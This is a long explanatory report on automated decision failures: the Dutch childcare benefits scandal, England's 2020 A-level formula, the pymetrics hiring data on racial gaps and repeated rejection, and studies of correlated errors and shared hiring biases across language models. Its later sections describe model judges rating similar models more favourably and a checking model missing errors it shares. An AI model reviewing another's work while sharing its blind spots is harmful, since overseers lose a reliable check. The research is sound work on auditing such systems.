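Some of the officials' own biases also reached the model. The tax office kept a separate blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). According to an article in the AI Incident Database, an audit found that the tax authorities had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", and being on the list raised a person's risk score for childcare benefits. An official's suspicion could therefore lead to a high risk score,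 which would look like independent evidence. The tax office also used to reclaim a family's entire benefit over small errors, so a check that found one could ruin the family.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents. In May 2018 the tax office still had records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' dual nationality. These figures don't show how many families lost money because of the model rather than an official's suspicion.

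The tax office should have deleted the nationality data in January 2014, so the fault lasted at least four years. It removed the data from the risk model first and finished deleting it from its systems in mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven raised the alarm. The daycare centre noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. The agency had seen that a tax official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. A single family could not have detected this pattern, but a daycare centre knows many families. The tax office denied the allegation at first. A parliamentary inquiry later found that there was institutional bias and that the authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, and the government resigned.

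Reading the list of the model's inputs would have shown, without any statistics, that it used nationality. A paired test could then have measured how much nationality changed the score. An audit of outcomes by nationality would also have caught the bias that came through the blacklist, which a check of the inputs might have missed.

Doubts about the tax office's algorithms continue. *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (Bits of Freedom, October 2025) discusses an investigation in which the data protection authority questioned whether about half of the algorithms used for tasks such as checking tax returns were lawful. The tax office thought reports that they were illegal were exaggerated.

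### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. When the pandemic stopped the exams in 2020, schools submitted the grade they expected each student to get in each subject, and ranked the students. Exam boards then calculated the final grades with a formula developed with the regulator, Ofqual. The formula combined the ranking with the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. It was a fixed statistical procedure, not machine learning. It was designed to keep the national pattern of grades close to that of earlier years, which was a policy choice.

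The fault was that a student's grade depended on how other students at the same school had done. Suppose nobody at a school has got above a B in chemistry for years, and this year's class did about as well in earlier exams as previous classes had. The best student in the class will probably get a B, however good their work is. One of the released emails in Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021) warned that the formula would penalise fast-improving schools.

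Exam boards lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised only 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). There were more than 700,000 entries that summer, so about 280,000 grades fell. Not every lowered grade was an error, because many of the teachers' grades were probably too generous. Teachers had given an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, and the formula reduced that share to 27.6%. The formula could get the national totals about right and still give many individual students the wrong grade, but the exact number is unknown because nobody sat the exams.

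It is less clear whether the formula was biased against poorer students. James Carr reported in Schools Week on results day that their grades had fallen more than those of better-off students, and that Ofqual had found "no evidence" of bias. In *Annex Q* (2020), Ofqual replied that the adjustments were similar overall. Students from better-off areas lost more at A and A*, and students from poorer areas lost more at lower grades.

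Students received their grades on 13 August 2020. Four days later, the authorities announced that each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. The fault was found without an audit because students and schools all saw the results on the same morning, and schools could compare them with the grades they had submitted.

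The grades could have been checked earlier. Before the results came out, the website *Ofqual grade calculation problems* used published data to forecast that the formula would lower 39% of grades, almost exactly the true figure. Ofqual had also tested its method's accuracy, and its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the tests. If schools had seen provisional grades a few weeks earlier, they could have reported the implausible ones before any university acted on them.

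### Two newer cases

Ordinary software has also caused more recent failures. In Britain, the tax authority took child benefit away from 23,000 families because its data falsely indicated that they had emigrated. The National Audit Office found that officials had dropped a check against payroll records because they lacked experienced staff, according to the Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026). That check could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain.

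US computer systems that decide who gets Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, have a history of errors. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a woman in Michigan who was denied cover in 2025 despite being eligible. She spent months contesting the decision before the state reversed it.

### Why some faults lasted longer than others

| Case | Kind of system | How long the fault lasted | What the people affected could see |
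|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk score | Machine learning | At least about six years | Usually nothing, since few knew of the score |
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | About four years | Their own debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning and officials' lists | At least four years | The loss of their benefit, but not the reason |
| A-level grades | Fixed formula | Four days | Their grade, which schools could compare with the teacher's |

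Automation caused harm quickly. The A-level formula lowered about 280,000 grades in one morning, while Robodebt took four years to reach 433,000 people. But the number of people affected does not explain how long each fault lasted. The health-risk model probably scored the most people, and its fault lasted longest. A large number of decisions makes a fault easier to find only if an inspector has the records and thinks to check them.

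The A-level results were unusual because everybody saw them at once and could compare them with another grade. Patients had nothing to compare their risk scores with, so the fault in the score stayed hidden until researchers obtained the data. Rejected job applicants are more like the patients, since they usually learn only that they were turned down.

Robodebt shows that exposing a fault is not always enough to end it. Its victims could see the mistake, tribunals had confirmed it and newspapers had reported it, but the government kept using the system. Inspection ends a fault sooner only if the inspector can stop the system or embarrass someone who can. The A-level students may also have had more political influence than welfare recipients, and the government had to decide quickly because universities were about to fill their places.

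These cases can't show how common such faults are, because they include only faults that someone found. They also don't show that people deciding separately would have done better. Dutch officials fed their own suspicions into the risk scores, and the American doctors corrected very little. Two of the four systems, Robodebt and the A-level formula, used no machine learning, so a law that required closer inspection only for systems that learn from data would have left them out.

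## What happens to applicants when one vendor screens for many employers?

Job applicants see only their own results, but a vendor that screens for many employers has all the applicants' results in one database. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such a database from pymetrics. It records 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

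Earlier researchers had either studied real applicants at a single employer or sent invented applications to many. Neither method can show whether a real person rejected by one company is more likely to be rejected by the next. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under a contract that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not change or block the findings.

### From games to a recommendation

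An employer that used pymetrics sent its applicants to a website to play 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as planning, trust, altruism and processing speed. In one game, players popped balloons, which was meant to show how much risk they would take. Software converted each person's play into a long list of numbers, and the model for the position turned those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a lower one meant "do not recommend". Because pymetrics had trained each model on a client's current employees, a high score meant the applicant played like those employees. The study has no data on whether such people do the job better.

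On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applications. Those applicants joined the pool that a human recruiter would consider, but they were not guaranteed an interview. The rest had little chance, because a recruiter cannot read about 2,400 applications for one position. Bommasani and colleagues therefore count "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is an assumption, since they could not see the employers' final decisions, and some clients received one of three or five grades instead of a yes or no. The researchers cite work on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters still shortlisted 18–31% of the people whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

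Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, during which the person could not play again. Suppose an applicant plays with a bad headache and reacts slowly. If ten employers each ran their own test on a different day, the headache would affect only one result. If all ten used pymetrics, it could lower the applicant's score at every one of them until the results expired, making the employers' errors correlated.

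Two pymetrics clients that use different models may get opposite recommendations for the same applicant, because the models weigh the same game results differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, describes people who apply to two pymetrics clients as "getting the same score, twice", but that is true only if both clients use the same model.

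### Racial gaps in individual positions

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, who had the lowest rate of the four largest racial groups. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had also pooled the company's results earlier and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US guidance. But that guidance applies to individual jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, they got a different result.

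| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, and 30.7% of all Black applicants had applied to at least one. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as each position's most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of those applications, or about 29%. For Asian applicants, the affected positions received 115,317 applications, and equal rates would have added 29,320 recommendations, or about 25%. These counts account for the chance findings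 expected when testing hundreds of positions. Without that adjustment, the share of positions with adverse impact rises to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, illustrates how pooling hides such gaps with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two gaps cancel out. Only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, so cancelling was probably not the main reason here. Positions with small gaps could also have diluted the large ones. Suppose ten positions each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants, and every position's model recommends 60 of the White applicants. If nine of the models each recommend 57 Black applicants and the tenth recommends 36, the pooled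 ratio is about 0.92, but the ratio at the tenth position is 0.60.

The gaps also varied by occupation. After allowing for chance results, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, appearing against women at 17 positions (1.75%) and against men at one.

The games did not ask for anyone's name or race, so the gaps must come from differences in how people played. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and repeats a friend's remark that risk aversion looks different for someone at the poverty line. She also suspects that pymetrics trained its models on employees who were not very diverse. The study did not test either explanation.

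Pymetrics did try to prevent such gaps by testing models for fairness before use and deploying only those that passed, according to Wilson et al. (2021), whose audit the company funded. But the people who later applied may have differed from those in the tests, especially as pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so one model could be used on several quite different groups of applicants.

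About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the size of the gaps is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since they missed some affected people and left out positions where too few applicants answered. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be off in either direction if applicants who withheld their race did better or worse than those who stated it.

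Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% listed the US as their country, 54% listed no country, and the most common city was London. US law would not cover many of these applications. When a position attracts people from several countries, a racial gap may also be partly a gap between countries, for example between applicants in India and Britain.

Stanford HAI's summary goes further than the evidence in describing the tools as increasing racial bias, because the study has no figures on whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The nearest comparison is an estimate by Kline and colleagues that employers discriminated against distinctively Black names in at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment. But they assigned names at random to otherwise similar applications, while the pymetrics figures compare real people who may have differed in many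 ways.

Lichtenberg reports that Harver, the talent company that now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The data contract gave pymetrics the right to have any corrective steps described in the researchers' paper, but the paper describes none.

### Measuring repeated rejection

An employer could have found the racial gaps in its own records, but those records would not have shown whether the same people were failing at one employer after another. Computer scientists had suspected such a pattern for some years. In 2022, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues asked in *Picking on the Same Person* whether sharing systems, or components such as data and models, leads to the same people getting the same result everywhere, which they called outcome homogenisation.

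A year later, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for it in commercial software that recognises speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text (*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*). They compared three products for each task. On one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the products had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472).

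Updates to the products did little to reduce the number of cases that all three got wrong. When one product improved, these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of the errors it fixed. For example, Amazon's 2021 update corrected 78 shared errors on a set of texts and created 78 new ones.

Bommasani and colleagues applied the same comparison to job applicants. Their baseline of independence starts from the rejection rate of each position. Suppose an applicant applies to three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance of three rejections is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. The chance of exactly one recommendation is the sum of the three ways to get one:

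0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 29%

In the same way, the chance of two recommendations is 44% and the chance of three is 21%. Statisticians call this set of chances a Poisson-binomial distribution. It is like the distribution of heads in a series of coin tosses, except that each coin may have a different bias. For people with k applications, the baseline rate of systemic rejection is the average, over all those people, of

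(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_k)

where s₁ to s_k are the selection rates of the positions to which that person applied. The observed rate is simply the share of those people who got no recommendation.

The share of applicants who got no recommendation was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have got none (0.418⁴). Of the people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation.

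The 4% figure has had the most publicity, but it represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure represents about 3,600 people and is much more reliable. In these data, 84% of applicants could not have been rejected repeatedly because they applied to only one position that pymetrics screened. They may also have applied for jobs screened by other vendors or by no vendor.

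The rates also count each position separately, even when several belong to the same employer. The average employer had 11 positions in the data, and employers often used one model for several positions. If someone applied for three jobs at one bank, the same model may have screened them each time, and three identical results would add to the excess over the baseline. The published rates do not separate this from rejection by different employers. Bommasani and colleagues found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model, but very few people had applied to two employers through the same model.

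Another complication is that people may submit many applications because they keep getting rejected. If applicants stop looking once an employer shows interest, those who reach ten applications will include many whom earlier employers rejected, even if every decision was independent. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people with several applications were also recommended everywhere they applied more often than the baseline predicts.

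### Running every model on the same people

A simulation avoids both complications. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, whereas a recruiter who reads an application twice may change their mind. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore find out how people would have fared if they had applied for other jobs. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on each. Because of changes in the company's computer systems, only 939 of the applicants had usable results.

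Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models, or 11%. If this person applied through ten models chosen at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all ten would reject them. With 25 applications, the chance of being rejected every time would fall to about 6%.

Nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They made a list of models for each applicant. If the applicant had applied through model A, and anyone else in the data had applied through both A and B, they added B to the list. The average list had 145 models, while the average person in the sample had actually faced 1.23. The researchers then drew a fixed number of models at random from each list and counted how many people got no recommendation.

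The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% once people applied through 25 models. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough, so by this measure an application to a pymetrics client counted for about two-fifths of an independent one. The exact figure depends on a few people with very few recommendations, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. But the gap cannot be due to people facing the same model repeatedly or to unsuccessful applicants staying in the search, so the different models must have tended to reject the same people.

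That could happen because the vendor's test has a shared fault or because some people really are less suitable for most of the jobs. Suppose 15% of applicants face an 88% chance of rejection at each position, while the other 85% face a 34% chance. The overall rejection rate is then 42%, about the same as in the data. Even if each applicant's results were otherwise independent, about 10% of people with four applications and 4% of people with ten would get no recommendation, matching the rates Bommasani and colleagues observed.

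The 15% in this example might be weak candidates for nearly every job, or good candidates who play the games unusually. The shared test is at fault only in the second case, and the data cannot separate the two because nobody measured how good the applicants were. In her interview with Smith, Bana suggests that employers let a random sample of applicants past the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they fare. If many low-scoring applicants did well, the employer would know that the model was rejecting good candidates.

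### Do separate employers reject people independently?

To see what happens without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues analysed the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to 108 large companies. Repeated rejection was close to the baseline in these data. Among fictitious applicants with two applications, 58.2% heard from neither employer, compared with a baseline of 57.7%. Among those with ten, 3.2% heard from no employer, compared with a baseline of 6.4%, but this is a difference of only four applicants out of 124. A statistical test across all numbers of applications showed no sign of a departure from independence. Bommasani and colleagues take this as evidence that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised algorithmic screening.

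The comparison is weak evidence because the experiment removed most of the reasons real employers would agree about an applicant. Kline and colleagues wanted to isolate the effects of traits such as race and sex, so they made the applications about equally attractive in other respects. Every applicant had relevant experience from two or three previous jobs. Each application listed past employers and a high school near the vacancy, so these details changed from one county to the next.

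Bommasani and colleagues had to reconstruct the applicants because the experiment did not follow an applicant with one fixed CV from company to company. They treated applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, sex and details such as whether the applicant was over 40, held an associate degree (a two-year college qualification) or belonged to certain clubs. As a result, most of what makes a real candidate strong or weak was either the same for everyone or different each time the "same" person applied.

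The traits that stayed fixed made little difference to the share of applicants ignored by every company. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. If ten companies contacted applicants at these rates but otherwise decided independently, all ten would ignore 5.6% of the white-named applicants and 7.3% of the Black-named ones, or 6.44% on average. Without the gap, the average would be 6.39%, a difference too small for any test on 124 applicants to detect. Names, even unusual ones, had no detectable effect beyond indicating race and sex.

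Kline and colleagues also bypassed the stage at which pymetrics operates. When an employer required a personality test or other assessment, the researchers filled in answers that would pass. If all 108 companies had bought their tests from one vendor whose scoring wrongly failed the same honest people everywhere, the fictitious applicants would still have passed, and their results could have looked just as independent.

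The experiment therefore shows that large companies respond nearly independently to applicants who are about equally good. It is weak evidence about how often separate employers would reject the same real person, whose weaknesses they can all notice. The right benchmark for the pymetrics data is higher than the rate expected if decisions were independent, but nobody has measured how much higher. If the benchmark is close to the observed rates, the shared vendor added little to them. The pymetrics models did have an extra source of agreement, because they all used results from one sitting of the same games, while separate recruiters may ask different questions on different days.

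Evidence from medicine also suggests that separate people can agree a good deal. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and this effect was stronger for the dermatologists. On the images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together almost exactly as often as independence would predict, which suggests that much of the excess came from difficult cases. Two doctors are a very small sample, and their medical training gave them a great deal in common, but recruiters may also have a great deal in common.

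The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The doctors' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. So even if two models agree less than two people overall, the models' shared errors may fall more heavily on one group.

Toups and colleagues did not adjust the baseline for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of decision-maker may be easy for another. They found that difficulty alone could explain the commercial software's shared failures only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as prone to error as the average, which they considered extreme. They also found that all three products sometimes failed on pictures whose meaning was clear to nearly every human judge. Difficulty therefore explains some shared failures, but probably not all.

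### From recommendations to jobs

The harm to applicants also depends on what employers do after the screening, and Bommasani and colleagues did not know who was hired. Some studies they cite found that following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but another found that people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who decided alone. A client that ignored pymetrics' recommendations would have reduced both the racial gaps and the repeated rejections, while one that added a second biased filter could have made them worse.

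The results may not hold for other vendors either. Pymetrics scored games, and a tool that reads CVs can use information that varies much more between applications, because people rewrite their CVs for each job. But a vendor that used a single model for all its clients would produce more agreement than pymetrics did with 555 models. The records also end in December 2022, and many newer screening tools use language models. Two rival vendors may build on the same language model, and even a complete database from one of them would not show how often both reject the same person.

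## Do different language models share the same biases?

If employers buy screening tools from several vendors, an applicant whom one tool rejects may still pass another. Having several vendors helps applicants only if the tools make different mistakes. Rival developers train their language models on overlapping public text, using similar methods, so even tools built on different models may reject the same good applicant.

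### How often models are wrong together

Researchers can look for shared mistakes by giving many models the same test and comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 350 models. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, Stanford's public ranking of models, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a similar ranking on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

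Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. The actual average was 60%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, but an undisclosed one seems likely.

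Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. An employer who buys the two best models from two different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

This measure has limited bearing on hiring, because two tools that answer only yes or no always give the same wrong answer when they misjudge the same applicant. How often they misjudge the same people matters more, and the correlation between their errors captures that. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this correlation for 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in mid-2026. The average was 0.46 on a mixture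 of fairly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Choosing models from different providers lowered it only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.46 on the easier tests and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder one.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once, which is the equivalent of systemic rejection. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model. But the result suggests that some problems defeat all the models for a common reason that pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

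### How much agreement is too much?

Two models with high accuracy will agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that allows for this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 9%, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option, which adds 3%. They would therefore agree on 52% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

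The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model gives 60% to option A and 40% to B, and the other gives 50% to each, their agreement on that question is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50%.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with the models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. The trend was stronger among post-trained models.

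Some sources of apparent agreement between models remain after adjusting for accuracy. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already-resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost as a single forecaster.

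But most of that 0.77 could come from how Spiro defines an error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions and independently pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the answers are "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is

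0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Two people who knew nothing about the questions and answered independently would therefore look almost as alike as the three models. The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also found no sign that human forecasters had started making the same errors as the models after ChatGPT's launch, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

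The measured correlation between models' errors also depends on the statistic used. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, but it was 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that gave less weight to questions with extremely large or small answers.

The most serious challenge to these measurements is that models can make the same errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and two models independently get 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. Each is wrong on 40% of the test, so a baseline calculated from accuracy alone predicts that both will be wrong on 16% of it. But both are wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. Their errors have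 a correlation of 0.375, about what Chen found for the 15 models on the harder test, even though neither model influences the other. The mix of strong and weak job applicants in the earlier example raised the rate of systemic rejection in the same way.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with difficulty included. One of the three, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on the original study. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates

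chance that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters for that question. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. Only agreement beyond what these probabilities predict counts as a sign of monoculture. With this baseline, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

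Jo and colleagues found, however, that their own baseline can hide a blind spot that every model shares. It estimates how hard a question is from the models' results, so the questions that expose the blind spot just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlations fell to the level of noise. The correlations returned as they added other companies' models, because some of those could answer questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

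Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data cannot show whether there is a monoculture. They did find some monoculture in the Hugging Face data, which cover a wider range of developers. The models there fell into two clusters that matched their families and developers better than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose a baseline for theoretical reasons, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines and explain any differences.

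Measuring difficulty with people instead of models avoids the circularity. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question. Kohli treated their majority answer as correct and the extent of their disagreement as a sign of difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main test, so the nine models were worth

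9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

This inverts the earlier formula for averaging out bias. An organisation could never get more than the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes, however many such models it added. A majority vote among the nine was right 72% of the time, while independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, and at most about a third of the gap on any of the three tests.

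The same calculation gave people between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That comparison favors people, though, because a mistake that most annotators made would count as the correct answer. Only departures from the majority count as human errors, and those are likely to be more scattered.

Whether to adjust the correlation between models for case difficulty depends on the purpose. An applicant whose unusual career confuses every model gets rejected everywhere, whether the models learned the same prejudice or the case is hard for anyone to judge. The unadjusted correlation is therefore the one to use when asking whether having several vendors protects that applicant. Asking whether models are worse than people in this respect requires adjusting for difficulty, because separate recruiters would also struggle with the hard cases.

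### When one model checks another

An employer might ask a second model to review the first one's decisions. The review catches a mistake only if the second model disagrees with it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models accept the same false claim in terms of their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors, r:

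p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Using an equally accurate second model whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the first model's lowers it to 8.2%. In this example, halving the second model's error rate helps more, lowering the share to 6.3% even with the correlation still at 0.36.

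Gorbett and colleagues found similar results in 15 open models from five families. They read each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the verdicts, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

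Contradictions reveal some shared errors even without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, and checking for contradictions won't reveal the error.

Models also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge, from their own knowledge, whether other models' written answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models with mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model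 that audits a screening tool may therefore approve biased decisions when it shares the tool's bias.

### Do models share biases about job applicants?

Most of these tests have right answers and do not involve groups of people, so they measure shared errors but not shared bias against groups such as older workers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested for shared bias by giving ten language models a vacancy and two applicants' profiles, and asking which applicant to interview. Each profile had a name, job title, degree, university, graduation year and a few skills. The researchers drew these details from statistics on real vacancies and online careers in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree.

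They then made eight versions of one of the two profiles. The name suggested a Black or White man or woman, and the graduation year suggested someone under 35 or over 45. Everything else stayed the same, as in other paired tests. Each model compared each version with the other, unchanged profile 20 times, ten times in each order, because models can favour whichever profile comes first. With ten pairs of profiles per occupation, each model made 121,600 choices. The callback rate is the share of the 20 trials in which the model chose the altered profile.

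Bone and colleagues ran the whole test on both the base and post-trained versions of each model. On average, the base models called older applicants back about 2 percentage points less often than younger ones, and the post-trained models about 6 points less often, a shift of 3.6 points before rounding. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The changes for race and sex were less consistent, and a few unusual models accounted for most of them. The post-trained models mostly favoured Black and female applicants slightly.

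The developer of one model, Olmo, has published versions from several stages of post-training. Olmo's gap against older applicants grew from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and hardly changed afterwards. Its reliance on qualifications also increased most during this stage. Results from one model don't establish where the bias arises in the others, but a common source is plausible because developers often use the same public datasets for supervised fine-tuning.

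To estimate systemic rejection, the researchers counted how often at least nine of the ten models had a callback rate below 50% for the same profile. This happened for 5.6% of profiles with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. The figure would have been about 1% if each model had preferred one of the two applicants at random, and about 50% if all ten had always agreed.

Most of the rise from 5.6% to 17.3% is not due to demographic bias. Bone and colleagues divided the models' agreement into two parts. They first averaged each profile's callback rate over its eight versions, which removes the effects of race, sex and age, and correlated these averages between models. They then correlated the changes in callback rate caused by altering those three traits. Post-training raised the correlation between the averages by 0.377 and the correlation between the changes by only 0.092.

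They attribute most of the first increase to better judgement of qualifications. Measures of how well a profile matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for the base models and 16.5% for the post-trained models. This difference supports their interpretation, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The measures also compare only the wording of titles, degrees and skills, and nobody knows which applicant would have done the job better. Some of the new agreement could come from shared arbitrary preferences, such as favouring certain universities.

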